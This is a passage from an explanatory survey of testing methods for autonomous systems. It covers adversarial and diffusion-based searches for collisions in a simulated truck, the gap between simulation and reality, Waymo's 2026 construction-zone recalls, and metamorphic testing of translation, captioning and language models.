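6. Add them to the collection, lower the threshold to match the new runs, and retrain the network on the dangerous part of the collection. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches a collision.

Suppose the most dangerous 30% of the random runs came within 8 metres. The network then trains on those runs and is given target distances between 0 and 8 metres. If 30% of the next batch comes within 5 metres, the target range narrows to between 0 and 5. The search approaches collisions in stages, so it can start from runs that contain none.

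By this rule, the search should continue until 30% of the new sequences end in a collision. The truck experiment stopped well short of that because the simulator limited the total running time. It ran 500 random and 500 generated sequences, with 24 collisions among them. Delecki and colleagues had allowed 50,000 to 100,000 simulations for each of their problems.

### What the searches found

After training, the team ran 300 new simulations with each search.

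| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Computing time | Computing cost per collision | Average log probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | 26.2 hours | no collisions | not comparable |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion | 300 | 3.1% | 3.9 hours | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The diffusion figure represents nine collisions, which is strictly 3.0%.

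The 94.6% measures how well AST had learned to choose harmful errors, and it can change a great deal while the driving software stays the same. In preliminary trials, tripling AST's learning rate, which controls how fast it adjusts, cut the share of collisions from 96% to 3%. The diffusion figure likewise depends on how long the network trained, so neither percentage is a crash rate. Only the random runs sample errors at the frequencies set by the disturbance model, and even their result of zero collisions applies to one cut-in manoeuvre under an assumed noise model.

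AST repeated itself because its reward doesn't favor variety. Once it has learned one pattern of errors that reliably causes a collision, a second adds no reward, and searching for one risks runs without a collision. The diffusion network is trained to reproduce its whole collection of dangerous sequences, so it loses accuracy if it leaves out a group of them.

The evidence that this makes the failures more varied comes mainly from Delecki and colleagues. They tested a simulated lunar lander with noisy readings of its position and angle, among other problems. To learn what its failures looked like, they ran two billion random simulations, which would have taken a single processor core 520 days. They then counted how many of these failures had a generated failure close by. The diffusion method covered 88% of them and AST covered 3%, although 91% of AST's runs failed and only 67% of the diffusion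 runs did. Warner and colleagues don't report this measure for the truck, and nine collisions would be too few to calculate it meaningfully.

The methods differ more clearly in likelihood. AST is meant to find the most probable failure, yet its failures were far less probable under the disturbance model than those of the diffusion method. Warner and colleagues found part of the reason in the errors AST introduced. The collision requires the perceived car to shift left, but AST first shifted it right, which made the sequence less probable without helping to cause the collision. The search had converged on a solution that worked but wasn't the best one, as Koren and colleagues had warned could happen.

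The cost figures cover rented computing time at $1.20 an hour and exclude training, staff and software licences. With training included, AST cost about $17 and the diffusion search about $20, while the random runs cost $31 and found nothing. All three sums are trivial for a truck manufacturer. But a developer wants to find distinct weaknesses, and if AST's collisions all follow one pattern, the cost of finding a weakness was $17 rather than two cents. One remedy is to vary the starting situation too. *Dynasto* (2026) combined a reinforcement-learning adversary with a search over starting conditions and found over 22% more failure patterns than the methods it was compared with, though in a much simpler highway simulator.

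### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

A collision that no driver could have prevented tells the developers little about their planner. To separate such cases, Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake. In its usual form, the calculation is

required deceleration = v² / (2d),

where v is the speed at which the truck is closing in and d is the gap. A truck that is 10 metres per second faster than the car ahead needs 5 m/s² if the gap is 10 metres, and 10 m/s² if it is 5 metres. The team set the limit at 7 m/s², the most the truck's brakes can deliver. Four of the nine diffusion collisions exceeded it, and the team classed them as unavoidable. It classed the other five as planner failures. In ten further runs, the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but did not touch.

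The calculation does not fully justify the two labels. On average, the truck crossed the limit 0.23 seconds before impact. No planner could have prevented the collision by then, but a more cautious one might have braked earlier, since the 1.5-second warning came an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. In the five planner failures, the truck had enough braking power, but its planner was working from a false position and may have responded sensibly to its input.

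Warner and colleagues don't explain how the required deceleration stayed below 7 m/s² in five collisions. When a truck runs into the back of a slower car, the required deceleration must exceed that value at some point, because it grows without limit as the gap closes. Perhaps the vehicles touched side by side, where the gap ahead matters little.

### Recurring noise patterns

A developer cannot tell what went wrong from a list of several hundred position errors. To find what the failures had in common, the team applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising large tables, to 300 failed AST runs.

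Each run becomes a row in a table D, with one error per time step. PCA finds the pattern over time that accounts for most of the differences between rows, then the pattern that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. If the columns of V_k hold the first k patterns, then D* = D V_k describes every run with only k numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts these short descriptions into groups. The team then reverses the calculation,

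D̂ = D* V_kᵀ + μ,

where μ is the average run, and obtains a typical full-length sequence of errors for each group. They call these sequences "eigenfailures".

The sideways errors changed over time in much the same way in every failure. The lengthwise errors varied more and fell into three groups, and three patterns explained only 40% of their variation. The largest values came just before the collision, so developers know which seconds to study. When the team replayed the eigenfailures, the truck collided in every scenario they tried.

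Warner and colleagues conclude that lengthwise errors affect the outcome more than sideways ones, but the opposite is at least as plausible. If a collision requires a particular sideways shift, all failures will share it, while errors that hardly matter can take any form. Their own remark that the shift to the left is necessary supports this reading.

The trained AST search also worked when the cut-in was 5 metres nearer or further away, with all 100 runs ending in a collision. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, report something similar for ships. They trained a version of AST to steer other vessels into the path of a ship with a collision avoidance system, and could still use it after replacing that system with another version. A developer could therefore keep a trained search as a regression test.

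An eigenfailure describes the errors that make the planner fail but doesn't identify the faulty rule inside it, which is easier to find with access to the code. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) built their tests from the structure of the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and the resulting problems disappeared.

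### Whether a sensor within the specification is safe enough

Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets their specification introduces errors no larger than those in the model, so the truck should be at least as safe with it as in the simulations. If so, developers could test the planner once and then fit any sensor that meets the specification. But the argument accounts only for the size of the errors, not the order in which they occur.

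The model draws a new error at every time step. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the planner averages 25 readings. Independent errors largely cancel out, so the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 / √25 = 0.04 metres. A camera mounted slightly askew might put the car 0.2 metres too far left in every reading. Each reading would be well within the specification, but averaging would not reduce the error.

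Assuming that errors are independent also distorts the ranking of failures. An independent error has a 16% chance of lying at least one standard deviation to the left, so the chance of 25 in a row is about 1 in 10²⁰, and the model treats such a run as practically impossible. If the error came from the mounting and stayed constant, the chance would be 16%. Lasting errors are also the most likely to do harm. Delecki and colleagues found that the lunar lander's failures came from roughly constant offsets in its readings, which made it drift off the landing pad.

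*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares independent and drifting noise, although it disturbs the steering and acceleration commands of simulated cars, not their sensors. The independent noise changed at each step, while errors in the drifting noise persisted for about half a second. Both had the same nominal strength σ, but the drifting noise has a standard deviation of σ / √(2θ), which is only half of σ at the paper's setting of θ = 2. Even so, the drifting noise lowered both planners' scores more. PlanTF, a planner trained to imitate human drivers, scored 84 out of 100 without noise, 52 with strong independent noise and 43 with strong drifting noise. CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 94, 88 and 87, so the effect depends heavily on the planner. Nobody has published the same comparison for the truck.

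Perception systems also make errors that a shift in position cannot represent, such as failing to detect a vehicle. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error. A detector that misses every tenth image and one that detects nothing for one second in every ten both have a detection rate of 90%, but a truck travels about 25 metres during the one-second gap. They recommend modelling errors as time series. *EMPERROR* (2024) trains a network to imitate the errors of a particular detector, which vary with the scene. Such a model would suit the truck better than a fixed distribution, but it would have to be rebuilt for every new detector. Avoiding that work was one reason for using a specification.

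### What simulation leaves out

Even with a perfect noise model, a simulated collision might not happen on a real road. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small physical car on indoor tracks with a simulation of the same car and tracks. They tested two driving systems. The modular system detected obstacles with a laser sensor and planned a path around them. The end-to-end system used a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while the computer inserts virtual objects into its live sensor data. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

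| System and track | Real car | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation missed real failures of both systems and showed failures of the end-to-end system that never happened on the real track. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, which suggests that perception caused its failures. The runs were few and used a toy-sized car, and chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 4 to 0 about one time in thirteen. Still, the result supports the decision to add position errors in the truck test, because a simulator that supplies perfect positions can hide this kind of failure.

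Simulation has done better at finding ordinary programming errors. In *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2017) studied 33 bugs from the development history of Mana, an experimental all-terrain robot at the French laboratory LAAS. Only one needed a detailed physical simulation, because it involved mechanical vibration.

The laboratory then ran a fairer test on Oz, a weeding robot sold by the company Naïo. According to LAAS, Naïo held five field test sessions of one to two hours each, while the researchers simulated 80 randomly generated situations five times each without knowing what Naïo had found. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues report that the simulation, despite its crude physics, revealed most of the software problems seen in the field, including the one that caused the majority of failures. It also revealed a problem that the field tests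 had missed. LAAS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems* says the manufacturer confirmed this problem. Some of the simulated failures would not have occurred in a real field.

The robot and car results are consistent because the faults lie in different places. A mistake in navigation code will show up in almost any simulated world that leads the robot into the situation that triggers it, but a failure that begins with a misread laser scan will show up only if the simulator reproduces the misreading. The truck's five planner failures fall between these two cases because the planner's response is real software behaviour but the errors that provoked it are assumed.

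Few studies check whether simulated and real tests give the same result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass-or-fail or disengagement rates. A simulation can produce realistic images and still give the wrong test result. According to the review, a small timing error can reverse the result near a braking threshold. The truck's 7 m/s² limit is such a threshold, and some of the nine collisions might change category, or not happen, if the real brakes responded a fraction of a second sooner or later than the simulated ones. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore the gap between simulation and reality.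 They could do so by replaying the eigenfailures on a test track with a real truck and a soft dummy car.

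## Robotaxi failures that appeared on the road

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo from the state's freeways. It judged their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). These zones were ordinary lane closures set up by road crews, rather than scenarios designed by testers.

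The DMV singled out two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break, when a Waymo car began to overtake them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

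California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving applies to its permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped its freeway trips in the rest of the country too, but its cars continued to run on city streets. Waymo had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

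### The same failure in spring and autumn

Waymo had already halted freeway driving once that year. It described the first halt in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one.

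Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Fixing the second problem requires changing how the software ranks hazards, because a car may recognise the cones and still steer between them to avoid something else. Waymo's software update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. The company began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

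Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. These may be the three cars in the Burlingame incident that the DMV described, but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November. A tester needs the correct date to know whether the failure came before or after the update.

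On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which, according to Rivers, appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall means a formal admission of a safety defect and usually a software update. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent remedy for this problem and kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned officers directing traffic at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions, something then temporarily blocked the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

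### Earlier repairs

Waymo's recall over gates and chains went more smoothly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already identified the weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It released the repair that November and had installed it on all affected cars by 26 December. The last collision in the report happened on 11 December, during the installation. Waymo issued the recall in May 2025, months after the repair, to meet its reporting obligations. The report states that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no failure rate before or after.

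Waymo's cars kept failing to wait for school buses after the company installed a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing the fix by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents that NHTSA knows of happened after that date, so it opened an inquiry into the recall a year later, as The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes.

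Philip Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counts the spring construction incidents as the third time a quick fix at Waymo led to further incidents and a recall. The earlier two cases involved flooded roads and school buses. Koopman, who worked on Ballista in the 1990s, argues that the company should have investigated thoroughly after the first Phoenix incident. The autumn incidents strengthen this criticism, but they don't show that the June update had no effect. Judging its effect would also require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update.

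### A good average and a repeatable failure

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, or 0.68 per million miles instead of 3.8.

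An outside analysis by IIHS came to a similar result. It compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities and found 81% fewer injury crashes, Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Austin was an exception to the generally lower crash rate. IIHS cautions in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the comparison requires laborious adjustments because companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. The data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

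The closures barely affect such averages. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. Even if closures did cause injuries, they are too rare to change the average much. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs past a closure, and that on those miles a Waymo car has 380 injury crashes per million miles, 100 times the average human rate. This would add 380 / 10,000 = 0.038 to Waymo's overall rate, raising it from 0.68 to about 0.72. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%.

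For the workers behind the cones, the relevant figure is the 380. Their risk also depends on the cars all running much the same software. If one Waymo car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too, whereas a human driver will probably notice a closure that the previous driver misread. The 13 spring incidents happened on only three days, seven of them on one day in the Bay Area.

### What Waymo has published about its tests

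In 2022 Waymo engineers published a method called Collision Avoidance Testing, which puts the company's driving software into simulated conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front of it. The software has to do at least as well as a model of an attentive, sober human driver. The scenarios come from human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge. The engineers wrote that the collection converges on a representative set for a given area of operation.

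This method does not cover a coned-off lane, because no other road user starts a conflict there. Waymo also runs trials on closed courses and then phased tests on public roads before it expands to a new city, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But the recall report on the spring incidents does not list the closures Waymo tested before its cars returned to freeways in June.

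Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's tests lacked closures like those of the autumn, or whether the software passed them in simulation and then failed on the road. Waymo needs more scenarios if the closures were missing, and a more realistic simulator or a stricter pass criterion if the software passed. Before the cars return, the DMV requires evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This requirement is incomplete as a robustness claim because it doesn't specify the range of closures or an acceptable failure rate.

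### From one closure to a family of tests

A tester could start from the incident of 18 May. Replaying it would show whether the new software handles that closure, but the next crew will place its cones differently. The tester therefore lists the features of the scene that could matter and gives each a few values. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that cars passed ramp closure signs, cones and flashing lights in the spring, so the list should include these. The values below are illustrative.

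| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance between cones | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 80 metres |
| Closure signs | None, on the ramp, on the main road, partly hidden |
| Lighting | Daylight, darkness, floodlights facing the car |
| Police vehicles | None, parked with lights flashing, parked with lights off, weaving slowly across the lanes |
| Other traffic | None, free-flowing, queuing, a car ahead that enters the closure |
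| Hazard in the open lane | None, debris, a slow vehicle |

Tests need realistic distances between cones to be valid. US guidance for road crews allows cones along a closed lane to be up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit, or 130 feet (about 40 metres) at 65 mph. If a lorry knocks one over, the gap becomes about 80 metres. A car fits through either gap easily, so the software has to treat the row of cones as a boundary even though it is mostly empty space.

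The table gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 2,880 combinations, which is feasible to run in a simulator but not on a test track. A common way to reduce the number is to choose tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. This takes at least 20 tests, the product of the lengths of the two longest lists, and usually a few more. It could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wide gap, a slow vehicle in the open lane and no sign. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 80 tests.

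The test oracle can begin with the safety invariant that no part of the car may ever be inside the closed area. The simulator can check this automatically because it contains the exact boundary. But the rule needs exceptions, since an officer may wave cars into a closed lane, and a driver may be right to swerve into an empty closed lane to avoid a crash. Waymo's software got this kind of priority wrong, so the tester has to write down which hazards justify entering. To grade the runs, the tester can record how far before the cones the car changed lanes or, if it entered the closure, how fast it was going.

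A car could satisfy the invariant by stopping in a live freeway lane whenever it detects a cone. The tester therefore also needs a rule against needless stops, and some scenes where the car should keep driving, such as one with cones stacked on the shoulder. Without these, a repair that makes the software more sensitive to cones would seem to have no downside, even if it caused needless stops.

Developers then add every failure and its close variants to the regression tests. An update that handles the original incident but fails when the cones are ten metres further apart has not removed the failure mode.

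Different incidents can also share a pattern. In the school bus cases, the car stopped correctly but set off too early. The recall over officers' signals also concerned cars that failed to stay stopped, according to Rivers. A tester can cover both with one template, in which the car gets a signal to stop, the signal is hidden for one, three or ten seconds, and the car must wait until it gets permission to go. The tester can then apply the template to situations where nobody has yet reported a failure, such as a worker with a stop sign or a barrier at a railway crossing.

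### Scenes missing from the list

The weaving police vehicle is in the table only because of the incident on Interstate 280. A tester working from the spring incidents would probably have listed parked vehicles, and searching that list could not have produced a traffic break. Waymo's June update was limited in a similar way. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the software detected a possible construction zone, but police can hold back traffic on any stretch of freeway.

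Field data can add scenes to the list. This worked well for the gates and chains, since Waymo had noticed the problem before the regulator asked about it. The drawback is that a car must first encounter the scene in traffic, where it could hit people standing behind the cones.

Language models can propose scenes before any car encounters them. For example, California's driver handbook describes how an officer weaves across the lanes during a traffic break, and it states that drivers should not pass the patrol car. A model given the handbook could have suggested both the scenario and its oracle. Such a model will also suggest scenes that are impossible or have no clear right answer, so someone still has to check that they are valid. It is less likely to suggest a situation that nobody has written about.

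Generating the scene is no longer the hardest part of testing. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera and laser data from written descriptions. Its examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded residential street. Three months later Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A tester can find this kind of failure by varying the car's speed in a flood scene that is already on the test list.

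No list will be complete, so the cars also need a safe response to scenes that nobody tested. Waymo's June changes let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. That helps only if the software or the staff detect a problem, and the cars in Phoenix had driven past the closure signs without recognising them.

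## Machine translation tested without reference translations

Someone testing a translation service on new sentences has no correct translations to check the output against, whereas a driving simulator contains the exact boundary of a closed lane. Developers usually test on sentences that people have already translated and compute a score such as BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the machine's translation shares with the human one. The score covers only those sentences, and it can stay high when one missing phrase changes the meaning.

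*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) gives an example from Zurich Zoo. The zoo's website stated in German that children up to 15 get in free on their birthday. Google Translate left out the birthday condition, and the zoo refused free entry to a 14-year-old whose father had relied on the translation. The English sentence was fluent and plausible, so he had no reason to suspect it.

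### A rule about two answers

When the correct answer is missing, metamorphic testing compares two related outputs using a metamorphic relation, which serves as a partial oracle. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026).

Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester doesn't know the sine of 1.2. The tester does know that sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. If the program returns 0.932 for 1.2 and 0.941 for π − 1.2, at least one answer is wrong. The first input, 1.2, is the source input, and π − 1.2 is the follow-up input. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as

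R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system under test. Whenever the inputs satisfy R_i, the outputs must satisfy R_o. For the sine program, R_i is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_o is equality. One relation can check any number of inputs, so the tester needs to write it only once.

A program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. One that returned the square of the sine would pass, because the squares of equal numbers are equal. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would expose that mistake. A program that always returned 0 would pass both, and the tester would need a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1, to catch it.

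The same approach works for sentences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. It should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. Translation is harder to test this way because changing a word should change the translation, so the tester has to decide which part of it must stay the same.

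### Replacing one word

He and colleagues assumed that replacing one word in a sentence with another of the same kind should leave the grammatical structure of its translation mostly unchanged. Their method, structure-invariant testing, has five steps.

1. It hides one noun or adjective in the source sentence. BERT, a language model from Google, proposes words that fit the gap, and the method keeps those with the same part of speech. BERT takes the surrounding words into account, so it is unlikely to turn "He came to a fork in the road" into "He came to a plate in the road".
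2. The translation service translates the original sentence and all its variants.
3. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, lists the links between the words of each translation, such as the link between a verb and its subject.
4. The method counts how often each type of link occurs in the two translations and adds up the differences between the counts.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, the method reports the original sentence together with the variant whose translation differs most.

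Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. Replacing "smart" with "cute" left the translation's structure unchanged, but replacing it with "tall" produced a Chinese sentence meaning "I live on campus, I am tall". The table below gives a simplified hand count of the links, ignoring punctuation.

| Type of link | "Smart" | "Tall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
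| Subject | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Phrase of place or company | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Preposition or similar word in such a phrase | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adjective describing a noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Particle joining the adjective to the noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second statement joined to the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance is 6 for "tall" and 0 for "cute". With a threshold of 4, which He and colleagues used in their main experiment, the method would report the sentence about tall people. They suggest a threshold of 15 for testers who want few false alarms, but by this count the method would miss the error at that threshold.

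### The results from 2019 and the tests used now

He and colleagues took 200 sentences from CNN articles on politics and business. Including variants of these, they sent about 2,000 English sentences to Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator for translation into Chinese. They inspected every report by hand and found a real error in 64 of 92 reports for Google, a precision of 69.5%, and in 70 of 100 for Bing. A simpler version that compared the translations character by character reached a precision of only 55% for Google and 59% for Bing. Raising the threshold to 15 increased the precision for Bing to 86% but produced fewer reports.

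Some of the errors would have badly misled readers. Bing translated the crime of "lying to Congress" as just lying in one sentence, and the American South as South Korea in another. Google translated "bastions of privilege" correctly but translated "prisoners of privilege" as "prisoners' privilege".

The precision figures are somewhat generous, because a report counted as correct if the translation of either the original or the variant contained an error. Translation errors were common at the time, so some reports may have been correct by chance. The team inspected only the pairs that the method reported, so the results don't show how many errors it missed or how much better it did than picking pairs at random.

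False alarms had three main causes. BERT sometimes produced an odd sentence, for instance by changing "on the way" to "on the fact", which has a different translation. The parser sometimes parsed a correct translation incorrectly. A sentence can also have several correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

The team also tried to repair a small translation model of their own by retraining it on correct translations of 105 sentences it had got wrong. The model then translated all 105 correctly, but this is weak evidence of a repair because it had just been trained on those translations. Its BLEU score on other sentences rose by only 0.13.

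These results are out of date, because some of the errors disappeared soon after the team published them in July 2019 and large language models now do much of the translating. Recent tests of these models use a different relation. The model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and the two English versions must have the same meaning. The tester needs neither a reference translation nor a judge who knows the other language.

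Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested 53 models in this way on 29 languages, with a panel of three language models comparing the English texts. Quality correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training. Models did worst in languages with little text there, such as Fijian, though the gap has narrowed with successive releases. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) uses the same method and argues that existing translation benchmarks have become too easy for the leading models. Neither study repeats the one-word test, so it is unclear how often current systems would fail it.

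Critics pointed out long ago that round-trip translation can reproduce the original sentence faithfully even when the translation in between is inaccurate. In the extreme case, a model that returned the English sentence untranslated both times would score perfectly. A good translation can also score badly because the model made a mistake translating it back. Burkert and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with those of professional annotators, which helps to show whether the scores can be trusted.

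### Relations that require a change

A relation can also require the output to change in a particular way. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, applied this to programs that describe photographs. Their tool, MetaIC, cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another. The new caption must then satisfy

objects(new caption) = objects(old caption) ∪ {pasted object}.

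A second relation checks whether the caption uses singular and plural correctly. When MetaIC pasted one cow into a picture of dogs on a beach, the caption mentioned two cows. Pasting a bird into a picture of elephants produced a caption that mentioned "a person in a garment".

MetaIC adjusts the pasted object's size and position so that the object is easy to see but does not hide what was already in the image. Yu and colleagues made 4,000 pairs of images and gave them to Microsoft's captioning service and five research models. MetaIC correctly reported errors in 16,825 of the 24,000 pairs of captions, or 70%. Its precision ranged from 84.9% to 98.4%. Some false alarms occurred because its list of object names was short, as when a caption called the pasted bird a parrot or changed "person" to "woman". Others came from grammar, because MetaIC treated "a pair of scissors" as a plural.

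For comparison, the team blurred the images or changed properties such as brightness, and required the caption to stay exactly the same. The precision of this test was only 13% to 41%. The requirement was too strict, since two differently worded captions can both be right.

High precision means that the captions were wrong, but it doesn't measure whether similar pictures occur in use. Only 120 of the 16,825 reports were due to an error in the caption of an original photograph. Nearly all the rest depended on a pasted object, and some of the models may have made errors because of unnatural edges or combinations of objects.

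*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces CheckList, a grid that helps testers of language software decide which relations to try. Its rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and its columns are three types of test. The examples below are for programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the failure rates are for the services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in late 2019.

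| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple sentences with a known answer | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" must not count as negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance: the answer must stay the same | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation: the answer may move only one way | Add "You are lame" to a message, which must not make it more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

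The last two types are metamorphic relations. In the first type, the tester instead chooses the answer and then builds sentences to fit it. For example, every sentence made from the template "I didn't [positive verb] the [thing]" is negative, so a tester can produce thousands without labelling any of them. As with Ballista, the failure rates don't measure how often the services failed in ordinary use.

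In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial service also used CheckList to find new bugs in a product it had already tested extensively.

### Hundreds of thousands of tests on language models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one statement follows from another, judging sentiment and identifying how two people or things are related. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation they checked. Rates ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%.

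The team then checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real failures. That suggests a true failure rate of roughly 11%, which is imprecise because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation. The other 38% were false alarms, a rate no higher than in earlier tests of translation software, some of which had rates as high as 57%.

Altered inputs caused the most false alarms. In one test, the tool misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but a program that measures similarity between words may treat "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers.

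Repeating the tests helps to identify failures caused by chance. The team ran each pair that violated the relation ten times in total, and only 28% of the pairs violated it every time. However, a failure that recurs reliably may still be a false alarm. False alarms caused by a badly altered input recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, because the input was still bad.

Relations based on formal logic largely avoid alterations that change the correct answer. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. They then restated the problem using 20 relations that preserve its logical meaning. For example, "All birds can fly" became "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Swapping ordinary words is riskier. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker has a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not,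 so a model would be right to change its answer.

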